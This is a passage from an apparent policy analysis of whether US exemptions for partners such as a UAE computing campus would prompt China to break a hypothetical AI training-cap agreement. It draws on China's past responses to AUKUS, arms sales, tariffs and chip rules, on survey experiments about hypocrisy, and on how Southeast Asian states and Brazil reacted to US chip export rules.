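China said the plan violated the purpose of the NPT, because nuclear-armed states would give a non-nuclear state tonnes of weapons-grade material. It accused the three governments of a double standard. They replied that the NPT does not ban naval reactors. The IAEA's standard inspection agreement allows a country to take nuclear material out of routine inspection for military uses other than weapons, although no country had used this provision for a submarine.

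China campaigned against AUKUS mainly inside the IAEA. From November 2021 it got the agency's governing board to discuss AUKUS as a separate agenda item, and it called for a special committee open to every member state. At the agency's general conference in September 2022, it proposed a resolution critical of the plan but withdrew it when it could not get enough support.

The submarines would patrol waters where the Chinese navy operates, so Beijing would have opposed them whatever fuel they used. It has criticised Brazil's plan for a nuclear-powered submarine much more mildly. China can partly defend the difference, because Brazil intends to make its own fuel and would not receive weapons-grade uranium from a nuclear power. But strategic rivalry explains the intensity of China's campaign against the submarines better than concern about inspections does.

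China did not respond to AUKUS with new economic penalties against Australia. It had restricted imports of Australian barley, wine and other goods in 2020, before AUKUS existed. It lifted most of these restrictions in 2023 and 2024, while the submarine plan was moving ahead. Beijing apparently valued good relations with Australia's new government more than another way to protest.

### Submarines for South Korea

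Donald Trump announced on 30 October 2025 that he had approved South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines, and said the country would build them at a shipyard in Philadelphia. South Korea would need American help with the fuel, as Australia did.

China's response was mild. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson said Beijing hoped both countries would meet their non-proliferation obligations and act in the interests of regional peace. China's ambassador in Seoul later expressed concern and asked South Korea to handle the matter carefully.

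The timing explains much of this. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on the day of the announcement and agreed on a trade truce. Xi was also visiting South Korea for the first time in 11 years and wanted better relations with its new president. On 10 November China suspended its month-old sanctions on five American subsidiaries of Hanwha Ocean, a South Korean shipbuilder, including the owner of the Philadelphia yard that Trump had named. Suspending them so soon after the announcement suggests that China cared more about the truce than about the submarines.

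South Korea had suffered much more in 2016 and 2017, when it agreed to host THAAD, an American missile defence system. China feared that the system's radar could track its missiles. Chinese authorities closed most of the supermarkets in China owned by Lotte, which had provided the land, and the number of Chinese tourists visiting South Korea fell by almost half in 2017. Although the United States had supplied the system, South Korea suffered most of the harm. The UAE might face similar pressure if it hosted a campus that exceeded a training cap, though China has more to lose from a quarrel with a Gulf state whose government it is courting.

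### Nuclear talks suspended in 2024

American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control on 6 November 2023. Over the next seven months, the United States approved four packages of arms and support for Taiwan, worth about $1 billion in total. According to Xiaodon Liang's *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (2024), they included $360 million in drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area before striking a target. Congress also provided $2 billion in military financing.

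On 17 July 2024 China announced that it would not hold another round of nuclear arms talks with the US. Its Foreign Ministry said US arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" and that Washington was fully responsible, as quoted in DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). A US spokesperson replied that China was making an arms race more likely.

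China had another reason to avoid these talks. Chinese officials routinely refuse to discuss limits while the American arsenal, at about 5,000 warheads, is so much larger than their own, according to Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*. If Beijing did not want to discuss its build-up, an arms sale to Taiwan gave it an excuse to stop. Its objection to the sales may also have been sincere, but the announcement alone is not enough to tell.

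China later loosened its terms for talks. In October 2026 its embassy in Washington still said talks would require respect for China's key interests, Sputnik reported. But Chinese and American officials had already met quietly that year to discuss an American allegation that China had conducted a nuclear test, and on 19 November China, Russia and the United States announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

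Xi's published remarks that day did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any arms control, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But Trump told Fox News that in private the Chinese had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons.

Washington kept arming Taiwan in the meantime. In December 2025 it approved arms packages worth more than $10 billion, about ten times the total that had preceded the suspension. China held talks in 2026 anyway, so the condition it had announced in July 2024 was negotiable.

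### Minerals as retaliation

China responded much more harshly when Washington restricted trade with China directly. In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers and weapons manufacturers use all three. China produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025, according to US government estimates cited in the Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

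The 2025 controls on rare earths had a wider effect. These metals go into powerful magnets for cars, missiles and other machines. On 4 April, two days after Trump announced large new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. The rules applied to every destination, so they also hurt European and Asian manufacturers. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May because it ran short of magnets.

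China announced a second set of rare earth controls on 9 October. The controls covered five more metals and required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence to export some products made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1% of the products' value. Ten days earlier, Washington had extended its trade blacklists to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted ones.

China retaliated in kind, answering export controls with export controls and copying the American practice of applying them abroad. Beijing's official reasons were national security and non-proliferation, but the timing is hard to explain except as retaliation. At the Busan meeting, both governments also agreed to suspend their autumn measures, which they would have had less reason to do together if the measures had been unrelated.

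China's export controls on minerals worked better than most of its protests over favours to US partners. They helped force Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war, the Hindustan Times reported. *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (The Business Times, 2026) describes a tacit bargain since then, in which the United States has mostly held back from new technology restrictions while China has kept exporting minerals. American officials still complained that rare earth magnets were arriving too slowly, and China's licence system lets it slow exports without an announcement.

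Minerals would give China a strong way to respond to an AI exemption that left the training limits unchanged. It could delay magnet shipments until Washington acted against the Gulf campus. But Washington could retaliate, and the trade dispute might damage the agreement even if the exemption had not.

### After the chip rule of November 2026

The rule on remote access endangered computing power that China needed. Analysts at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027. China's Commerce Ministry at first threatened countermeasures.

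A week later, the ministry extended China's suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, three days before the suspension was due to expire on 27 November. Beijing could have retaliated by letting it lapse. A subsidiary of China Southern Airlines also agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets.

Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, told the Hindustan Times that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, and could still act later. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University thought Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the trade truce but retained a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further. Beijing also had reasons to keep things calm, because Xi was due to meet Trump again in December and a major Communist Party congress was coming in 2027.

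On 30 November China announced export controls on some advanced legged robots, effective from 29 December. Exporters will need a licence for robots that meet certain performance thresholds, such as a speed of at least 20 kilometres an hour, and for related parts and software, according to The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026).

The announcement came two weeks after the chip rule and could have been the promised countermeasure, but published reports give three other explanations. The official one, in Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), was that the robots have military uses and that China has non-proliferation duties. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) called the move a tit-for-tat response to American restrictions on foreign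 robots in July, not to the chip rule. In the same report, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University said China was systematically controlling technologies in which its companies play a key role.

The controls would also be an odd way to punish the United States. They apply to all countries, and Chinese companies made 97% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first nine months of 2026. The share price of Unitree, which earns over 40% of its revenue abroad, fell about 8%.

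When Beijing wants people to recognise retaliation, it tends to say so. In August 2026 it announced tighter controls on drone exports, a security review of imported printers and copiers, and the listing of six American organisations. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) presented the package as a response to American restrictions on Chinese companies. By 1 December, Beijing had not declared any measure to be a response to the chip rule, which the Commerce Ministry was still protesting about, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026). The robot controls may have been partly such a response, but there is little evidence for that beyond their date.

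China also kept talking to the United States about AI. In Shenzhen, three days after Washington published the rule, Xi and Trump promised to cooperate more on AI, according to the Chinese account in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. In 2024, China had suspended nuclear talks over something that harmed it much less directly. It probably values AI talks more than nuclear talks, or expected more from Trump than from Joe Biden in his last months in office.

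### Binding promises that China may have broken

None of the favours to Taiwan, India, Australia or South Korea led China to leave a binding arms control treaty, and none is known to have led it to break one. Two accusations that China violated treaties are the closest to exceptions, but neither has a visible connection to American favours.

In 1995, only three years after joining the NPT, China reportedly sold Pakistan ring magnets for uranium-enrichment centrifuges at a facility closed to inspectors. *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Kan, 1996) reports that some Chinese nuclear transfers to Pakistan and Iran may have violated the treaty. Neither government linked the sale to a favour for a US partner, and the Clinton administration decided that it did not warrant sanctions.

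The other accusation is that China conducted a small nuclear test in June 2020, with the force of about 10 tons of explosive. If confirmed, this would violate the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). But that treaty has never entered into force, and China has signed but not ratified it, so China's duties under it are weaker than a full member's.

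The clearest example comes from trade. In March 2018 the United States imposed tariffs on steel and aluminium, citing national security, but temporarily exempted the European Union and six countries, including Canada, Australia and South Korea. China's Commerce Ministry complained that the tariffs targeted only a few countries and violated the principle of non-discrimination. On 2 April China suspended some of its tariff commitments under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules and put extra duties on about $3 billion of American goods, such as pork, fruit and wine.

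China said WTO rules allowed its retaliatory tariffs because the American tariffs were really "safeguards", temporary protection that affected exporters may answer with tariffs of their own. A WTO panel disagreed in August 2023 and found that China had broken its commitments. Another panel had already found the American tariffs unlawful. Each government appealed the ruling against it to the WTO's appeals body, which had no judges left, so neither ruling took effect.

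This case meets the definition of defection, since China openly stopped keeping a binding promise and cited unequal treatment. But the American tariffs would have hurt Chinese exporters even if Washington had exempted nobody. Trump had also just announced plans for much larger tariffs on Chinese goods, so Beijing may mainly have wanted to show it would fight back. China limited its duties to an amount it said offset its losses, and it stayed in the WTO.

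| American act | China's stated reason | What China did | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16s for Taiwan, 1992 | Broken promise, interference | Left five-power arms talks | Suspended talks |
| The same sale | None linking the two | Sent M-11 missiles to Pakistan | Matching exemption, if connected |
| Waiver for India, 2008 | Earlier contract with Pakistan | Built Chashma 3 and 4 | Probably a matching exemption |
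| Steel tariffs with exemptions, 2018 | Discrimination, right to respond | Suspended some WTO tariff commitments | Limited defection from a binding treaty |
| AUKUS, 2021 | Non-proliferation, double standard | Campaigned at the IAEA | Protest |
| Arms for Taiwan, 2023–24 | Damaged political atmosphere | Refused more nuclear talks | Suspended talks |
| Tariffs and blacklists, 2025 | National security, non-proliferation | Controlled rare earth exports | Retaliation elsewhere |
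| South Korean submarines, 2025 | Non-proliferation | Urged caution | Protest |
| Chip rule, November 2026 | Broken understanding between leaders | Threatened countermeasures | Protest, as of early December |

### Why the record may not carry over to AI

China seems to prefer responses that it can reverse and that do it little harm. It can resume talks and suspend mineral bans, and it earned money from the missiles and reactors it sent to Pakistan. Even the 2018 tariffs were limited. If so, China would answer an exemption for a Gulf campus with complaints, delayed inspections, slower magnet shipments or a favour to Pakistan, while still keeping to the training cap.

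The main objection to relying on these cases is that China had almost nothing to gain from defection. The NPT lets China keep its nuclear weapons and forbids Japan and South Korea from acquiring any. If China had left the treaty over AUKUS, it would have freed itself from very few restrictions and given its neighbours a reason to reconsider their own promises. Its decision to stay is therefore weak evidence of patience. By contrast, a training cap would restrict what Chinese laboratories most want to do, so China would have more to gain by leaving.

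No past treaty has restricted China on a technology it considers as important as AI. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told The Business Times that export controls upset Chinese leaders more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan. The November rule is the closest comparison, and China's restraint then is some evidence for the more reassuring view, because a third of its expected computing power was at stake. But Beijing was under no AI limits that it could drop in response. It also had a truce to protect and hoped that Trump would overrule the officials behind the rule. If an exemption looked permanent and Chinese leaders expected no friendlier decision-maker, they would have less reason to wait.

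The record also omits whatever China managed to hide. Outsiders learned of the M-11 and ring magnet transfers through American intelligence, and both involved items that China had promised to restrict or was accused of having no right to sell. Protests and suspended talks are public, so they are bound to make up a large share of the known cases. A secret training run above the cap would not appear in a record like this until somebody discovered it.

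## What surveys and statistics show about hypocrisy and compliance

Experiments show that Americans become less willing to punish another country when it points out that the United States does the same thing. There is much less evidence that American hypocrisy causes other governments to break agreements. If the same is true of AI agreements, an exemption for a Gulf campus would do more to protect China from punishment after it broke an agreement than to make it want to break one.

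None of this research is about AI treaties, and much of it measures what citizens think, not what governments do. But it lets researchers compare many cases or vary one detail at a time, which they can't do with the history of a few nuclear disputes.

### Whether American disarmament changes what others do

Researchers have mostly looked for this effect in nuclear policy. Many people expect other states to support nonproliferation more when the nuclear powers act on their NPT promise to work towards disarmament, an idea scholars call linkage.

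Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, examined the arguments for and against linkage, the idea that disarmament by nuclear powers increases other countries' support for nonproliferation, but did not run a statistical test. Critics of linkage point out that the United States and Russia have cut their arsenals substantially without winning noticeably more support. Some fear that an ally that relies on American nuclear protection might want its own bomb if the American arsenal shrank. Knopf concluded that signs of commitment to disarmament would tend to increase support for nonproliferation, but that disarmament would not be enough on its own because many other things affect governments' decisions.

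Supporting a rule is different from obeying it. Reif (2013) cited a bipartisan US commission that in 2009 doubted whether American nuclear cuts alone would have any positive effect on countries like North Korea and Iran, but warned that other nations might not support nonproliferation efforts if the nuclear powers took no further steps. Similarly, the United States might lose some help enforcing an AI cap if it exempted its allies, without any effect on whether China complied.

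Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, statistically compared the size of the US arsenal since 1945 with whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether they gave others sensitive nuclear help, and how they voted on nonproliferation in the UN Security Council. He found no measurable relationship with any of these. Security, economic and political factors explained states' decisions, and American nuclear policy explained little or nothing more.

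This is evidence against a large effect, but a small one would be hard to detect because only nine other states have ever built nuclear weapons. The research is also fairly new. Gartzke and Kroenig noted that scholars had spent decades studying why states want the bomb but had rarely examined how other governments' policies encourage or slow its spread.

### Why arsenal size is a poor measure of favouritism

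The number of American warheads does not show how Washington treats its friends. The US stockpile fell from about 10,000 warheads in 2003 to about 5,000 in 2009, a great improvement in American conduct if judged by arsenal size. But Washington also obtained the nuclear trade waiver for India during those years, and a government that resented the waiver would say American conduct got worse.

The arsenal-size measure also has the same value for every country in a given year. In 1975 the number of American warheads was the same for Egypt as for Brazil, but only Egypt bordered Israel. The measure therefore cannot show whether states with a favoured rival behave differently from states without one.

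A better measure would record, for each state in each year, whether Washington was tolerating a nuclear programme run by one of that state's rivals. Researchers could then check whether the state became more likely to break its own promises after Washington began doing so. They would still have trouble telling whether the state was acting out of resentment at Washington's favouritism or fear of the rival, because a rival with the bomb is also a military threat.

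Anyone counting lenient acts would also have to work out why Washington was lenient. Kroenig has compared two theories of why great powers oppose some nuclear programmes more than others. One is that they worry less when friends get the bomb. The other is that they object most where a bomb would limit their own ability to use military force. If the second theory is right, some apparent favours really reflect military calculations, and a count would mix them with real favours.

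### Pointing to American misdeeds

The political scientists Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin tested how well accusations of hypocrisy work on the American public. In August and September 2021 they surveyed 2,452 US adults, who each read two fictional news stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government secretly gave $60 million to a candidate in a French presidential election. In the other, a government held refugees in abusive detention centres and planned to deport them. In both stories the United States condemned the government and promised to punish it.

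Chow and Levin randomly varied whether the offender was Russia, Turkey or Germany, and how it replied. Some respondents read that it had made no comment or denied wrongdoing. Others read that it had accused the United States of double standards, and that independent fact-checkers had confirmed what it said about American conduct. Compared with no comment, the accusations had these effects:

| American conduct mentioned in the reply | Approval of the US response | Support for sanctions |
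|---|---|---|
| Similar and recent | Down 18 points | Down 10 points |
| Similar but decades old | Down 13 points | Down 9 points |
| Unrelated (torture of terrorism suspects) | Down 7 points | No significant change |

The accuser's identity made little difference. Approval fell by 21 points when Russia made the accusation and by 22 when Germany did. Doubt about American sincerity, the largest factor Chow and Levin identified, accounted for nearly a third of the fall. Only about 5% of the fall came from respondents deciding that the two countries were morally equivalent.

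A January 2022 survey of another 3,200 adults tested possible US responses to the accusation. None helped in the election story. In the refugee story, admitting the problem and describing reforms reduced the loss of approval by 11 points, and citing America's wider record of helping refugees reduced it by 8.

Suppose China exceeded a training cap, Washington proposed sanctions, and Beijing pointed to a Gulf campus that American officials had ignored a year earlier. Accusations like this one, which are recent and about the same conduct, worked best. If the accusation lowered public support for sanctions by 10 points, China would have slightly less to lose by breaking the agreement.

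The effect might well be smaller in the Gulf case, though. In the experiment, the United States had committed the misdeed itself, whereas in the Gulf it would have tolerated a partner's. Americans might find the two cases less similar, unless an American laboratory had rented the machines. They would also hear conflicting accounts of what the campus had done, without fact-checkers to settle the matter. The offenders in these stories had already acted, so the results do not show whether a good excuse makes a government more likely to break a rule.

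### How Chinese citizens respond to American criticism

Beijing would also want its own citizens to accept the decision. In *Citizens and Condemnation*, Gruffydd-Jones (2018) studied how the Chinese government uses foreign criticism for this purpose. He collected 1,337 instances of foreign pressure over human rights in China between 1979 and 2011 and checked which ones the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported.

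The newspaper reported 228 foreign criticisms of China, which is a lot given how much the government censors. It was up to about twice as likely to report criticism from the United States as from other Western sources, and it almost never reported criticism from elsewhere. In the four weeks after a geopolitical incident between the United States and China, it carried about five times as much American criticism as at other times. But it hardly ever reported criticism that revealed specific abuses, such as the torture of a named person. Gruffydd-Jones argued that officials choose criticism that readers will see as an attack on the nation.

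An online survey of 1,200 Chinese people in February 2016 tested how foreign criticism affects views of women's rights in China. One group read that an American spokeswoman had criticised women's rights in China, another read the same words from an African Union spokeswoman, and a third read nothing. The American criticism made people about 7 percentage points less likely to think women's rights needed improvement, and about 8 points less willing to sign a petition. The African Union's criticism had no effect. The backlash disappeared when respondents then read that the American spokeswoman blamed the government and not the Chinese people.

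Hypocrisy does not seem to explain the difference. Gruffydd-Jones also interviewed 100 people in public places, and many of them called the African Union hypocritical because African countries had their own problems with gender equality. Yet the African Union's criticism caused no backlash in the survey. The backlash was stronger among people who distrusted Washington's policy towards China, so that distrust fits the results better.

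Evidence from real events is consistent with this. In the five days after Barack Obama met the Dalai Lama in 2011, Chinese people with above-average patriotism were over 11 percentage points more likely to call their country democratic than before the meeting.

The survey's respondents were richer, better educated and more urban than the population as a whole, and it measured only their immediate reactions. Research restrictions in China kept Gruffydd-Jones from asking about more sensitive subjects, on which people might react differently.

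If distrust matters more than hypocrisy, Beijing could build public support at home for leaving an agreement by presenting a Gulf exemption as part of an American plan to hold China back. But it could present a chip rule or an arms sale the same way, so it would not need an exemption to do this.

### Tough talk and restraint

Chinese leaders might also fear looking weak if they complained about an exemption and then did nothing. Weiss and Dafoe's *Authoritarian audiences, rhetoric, and propaganda in international crises* (2019) examined this fear with two survey experiments in China about territorial and maritime disputes. One used a hypothetical crisis, and the other reminded respondents of selected recent events. Both measured citizens' approval of their government's performance.

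Citizens disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened to use force. But they approved of vague threats, even when the government didn't act on them. They were also more willing to accept restraint when the government justified it by saying China would succeed later.

China's usual promise of "necessary measures" is a vague threat of this kind. Beijing could make the same promise in response to a Gulf campus, still comply with the cap, and perhaps even gain approval at home. Setting a public deadline would be riskier, because citizens might hold the government to it.

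However, people may care less about a limit on computing power than about a territorial dispute, which is much easier to understand. They may also judge the limit by its economic costs. When Chinese respondents assessed hypothetical outcomes of the trade war with the United States, their approval depended on the economic consequences as well as on how resolute their government looked.

A third country's behaviour can matter too. *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* found evidence that Russia's aggression affected how willing Chinese citizens were to support military force. This is closer to the Gulf problem, in which China would be reacting to another state's breach, but the United States had not permitted Russia's breach.

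### Whether citizens want to match others' failures

An exemption would be more dangerous to an agreement if people thought their country should stop complying whenever another did. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, found little support for this view in climate policy. They analysed a World Bank poll that asked people in 16 countries whether their country should limit emissions if others agreed to, and whether it would have a responsibility to act if others did not agree.

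On average, 86% wanted their country to act whether or not others did. In China, 96% of 960 respondents wanted this, and 2% wanted their country to act only if others did. In the United States, 73% wanted action regardless, and 12% wanted it only if others acted.

The Chinese figure is probably too high, because the word "responsibility" may have encouraged people to say yes. A separate survey used a more balanced question in the United States and 12 European countries, but nobody asked that question in China. In that survey, 79% still wanted to do as much as possible even if others did less, and Tingley and Tomz concluded that the wording had not produced their result. But in Turkey, which was in both surveys, support was 87% with the World Bank's questions and 61% with the balanced one.

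Tingley and Tomz also asked 708 American adults how the US should change its fossil fuel use in five situations, ranging from a large increase in other countries' use to a large decrease. They scored the answers from −100, for a large American increase, to 100, for a large cut. The average was 53 when other countries changed nothing, rose above 70 when they made large cuts, and did not fall when they burned more. A few people wanted the US to pollute more in response to increases elsewhere, but about as many wanted it to cut more to compensate. The respondents came from an online work platform and were more liberal than the US population, although the pattern was similar among Republicans.

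People were more willing to retaliate in other ways. Many supported imposing economic sanctions on polluters or shaming them internationally, especially when the polluter was violating a treaty. China would be retaliating in a similar way if it slowed mineral exports in response to a Gulf campus.

Later climate research is less clear. Experiments in France, Germany, Britain and the United States found that people were more likely to support costly policies when other countries had them too. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* reported three experiments in ten major emitters, in which one country's pledges increased support for ambitious policies in others only when the pledges were unconditional. If public opinion on AI worked the same way, a Chinese offer to accept a lower cap once Washington ended its exemption might win little public support abroad.

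However, citizens who would tolerate free riding on emissions might not tolerate it on AI. A country that burns less coal gets cleaner air even if its rival burns more, and it does not become much weaker than that rival. If China stopped training large models while American laboratories used a Gulf campus, it could fall behind in a technology its leaders consider vital.

### An experiment on an AI exemption

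No published survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether Chinese citizens or experts would support an agreement to limit AI, or how US exemptions for allies would affect that support. Polls usually cover AI in general. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The poll did not cover limits on AI, but a public this positive about the technology might welcome the end of a cap even without a US exemption to justify it.

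No study has tested whether China would leave an AI agreement because of a third state's exemption. Surveys can't observe Chinese leaders making that decision, but researchers could use them to test how the Chinese public would react to it.

Every respondent would read that China and the United States had agreed to cap AI training and that another member had exceeded the cap by a stated amount. The story would randomly vary whether that member was a close American partner or had no special ties to Washington, and whether the United States punished it or did nothing. Respondents would then read that China had left the agreement and say whether they approved of its decision.

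Suppose 40% approved when the United States punished the offender, whichever country it was. When the United States did nothing, approval rose to 52% if the offender was an unaligned country and 60% if it was an American partner. Of the 20-point increase in the partner's case, 12 points would come from seeing a rule go unenforced and only 8 from favouritism. A survey that asked only about the partner would wrongly make all 20 points look like a response to the double standard.

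An experiment would need about 4,900 people, roughly four times as many as Gruffydd-Jones surveyed, to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference of this kind. With a larger sample, researchers could also vary whether an American laboratory had used the machines, and whether China protested, gave Pakistan a matching exemption, suspended the agreement or left it. Varying China's response would be useful because people might approve of any firm response without especially wanting China to leave.

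Respondents might also say what they thought the government wanted to hear. One remedy is to show them a list of statements and ask only how many they agree with. Half would see an additional statement in favour of leaving the agreement. The difference between the two groups' average counts would estimate the share of people who agreed with that statement, without any individual having to reveal their view. This method makes the estimates less precise, so it would require an even larger sample. The researchers would also need permission to ask about a treaty their government had signed, which might be easier to get while the treaty was still hypothetical.

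## How nonaligned states would read the exemptions

If China broke an AI limits agreement and blamed an American exemption for Abu Dhabi, governments in Jakarta, Brasília and New Delhi would have to decide whether to accept that explanation and whether to respond. Judging by their response to American chip rules, most of them would probably ask Washington for the same exemption before siding with China.

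### What these governments could do for or against China

Whether nonaligned states publicly accept or reject China's justification might have little effect on the penalties China faces. China can veto sanctions in the UN Security Council, so any penalties would have to come from countries that chose to impose them. In March 2022 the UN General Assembly voted by 141 to 5 to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore all voted in favour, but of these only Singapore imposed its own sanctions on Russia. India abstained, and then bought far more Russian oil than before.

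These countries trade much more with China than with Russia, so they would be even less likely to penalise China, whatever they thought of its reasons for breaking the agreement. An exemption could lose Washington their sympathy without sparing China many penalties, because few of them would have imposed any.

Nonaligned states have more influence as hosts of computing power. Industry estimates in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* suggest that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Citing the White House, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation said in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that the Chinese company Moonshot had used Nvidia servers in Thailand to train its Kimi K3 model. If China dropped the cap, its laboratories would want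 such machines, and the host governments could grant or deny access. Washington would also have influence, since it could stop deliveries of new American chips.

The hosts would also decide whether treaty inspectors could enter. Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users, so an inspector counting chips there would need the government's help to learn who was using them. Egypt and Brazil refused stronger nuclear inspections while keeping their main promises, and a government that resented an AI exemption could do the same. A Chinese training run would then be easier to hide among other customers' work at a Malaysian data centre.

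### Few official objections to the 2025 tiers

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 should have been a good test of resentment because it openly ranked countries, placing India, Brazil, Malaysia and Indonesia below Japan and Germany. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) warned that other nations might see it as coercion and as an attempt to entrench American companies.

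The European Commission made one of the clearest official complaints, saying on the day of the announcement that it was concerned about the restrictions on some EU member states. Malaysia and Brazil did not protest as prominently. That may be weak evidence of how they felt, since the Biden administration was about to leave office.

India bargained for better access. In February 2025 its prime minister, Narendra Modi, and Donald Trump agreed to prepare a plan for building large American-supplied AI infrastructure in India. In a joint statement on trade a year later, the two countries promised to increase trade in the processors that data centres use. Neither text included a demand for equal treatment for the other countries in India's tier.

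Two Indonesian analysts disagreed about the US limits on AI chip exports in *Biden Batasi Ekspor Cip AI ke RI, Pengamat Singgung Perang Dagang* (2025). Heru Sutadi, who runs a technology research institute, suspected that the limits were an American strategy to dominate trade, though he expected them to do Indonesia little harm. Ian Yosef M. Edward of the Bandung Institute of Technology thought they might even help Indonesia. He reasoned that because they restricted all of Southeast Asia, countries on good terms with Washington would have an advantage, and he counted Indonesia among them.

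### Five answers to the licence rule of November 2026

BIS announced the licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil four months after it promoted the UAE. The official responses described here were mostly about how to keep receiving chips, and none compared the two decisions.

Singapore had good reason to feel wronged. It had signed an American-led declaration on AI supply chains the day before the announcement, and its authorities had complained that week of getting little American help in investigating Megaspeed, a local cloud company accused of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Yet two ministries responded that they were exploring "trusted access for Singapore companies" with US officials and would not condone firms that used Singapore to evade other countries' export controls, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to 'carefully' study new US advanced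 semiconductor export controls*.

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong went further and offered to facilitate American checks inside Singapore, according to the news aggregator Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Singapore had already worked with Washington to check Megaspeed on site in June 2025. Wong also argued that the problem looked larger than it was. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's recorded chip revenue, but only about 1% of the chips ended up in use there, because most chips whose sales are booked in Singapore go straight to other countries.

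Asked about the US curbs on AI chips, Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said, "We will comply" (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that anyone who wanted American chips had to follow American rules, and that his ministry would pass the requirements on to all 117 approved data centre projects once it had official details (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*).

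Compliance could be expensive for Malaysia. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that in the worst case the rule would cut economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. The government may also be unable to do everything Washington expects. On 1 December Johari told parliament that officials did not know who was importing the chips and that he had asked the United States for a list, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

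Thailand is a US treaty ally, but its investment board has called neutrality between the US and China essential and wants policies that fit both, according to The Nation Thailand's *Thailand Crackdown*. Before the rule came out, Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul said American curbs were unlikely to affect the country (UDN's *美嚴管先進AI晶片出口 泰國專家：資料中心投資恐延宕*). Afterwards, Vice Commerce Minister Kirida Bhaopichitr said Thailand would have to talk to Washington "to make sure that the chips are coming" and promised action against re-exporters.

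Of the five, only Indonesia mentioned nonalignment in the statements described here. Its digital minister, Meutya Hafid, called the country both a friend of the United States and consistently nonaligned, and said its use of chips broke no international law (The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026)). In a statement to CNA, the government asked for technical talks and continued access for legitimate businesses (*US AI chip export curbs*).

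By 26 November Nvidia had reportedly paused AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries while it worked out how to comply, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*. Meutya responded the next day less angrily than she might have, announcing a joint position across ministries, stronger enforcement and more dialogue with Washington. She asked data centre operators to know their customers and what those customers were computing (*AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah*, 2026), which is much the same information a treaty inspector would want.

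Brazil's government stressed that the US rule on chip sales was an authorisation requirement, not a ban, and set up a task force under two ministries to measure its effects (Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA para chips* (2026)). Unnamed officials told Folha de Pernambuco that Brazil might contest the rule or negotiate, but that it had caused no significant concern (*Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*). They acknowledged how much control the United States had over the supply of these chips.

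That dependence may explain the mild tone, because Brazil does not always defer to Washington. In September President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva rejected an American request for priority access to Brazil's critical minerals and called the terms "unacceptable", according to Xinhua's *Brazil's Lula rejects U.S. critical minerals proposal* (2026). Brazil could refuse that request without losing something it needed from the United States.

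People outside government complained more openly. ABES, a Brazilian software industry association, said the exception for American-owned companies could create unequal competition in Brazil. In *Entre Washington e Pequim*, Antonelli (2026) took Washington's security reasons seriously but thought the rule limited Brazil's technological sovereignty. The Jakarta Post editorial *Chip diplomacy* (2026) expressed fear that Indonesia would become "collateral damage". These critics objected to the treatment of American companies or to their own country's dependence, not to the favours for the Gulf.

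Two weeks of statements are limited evidence, especially since officials who need licences have good reason to hide any anger about the UAE. They may say more in the formal comments on the rule, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

### Two AI groups with overlapping interests

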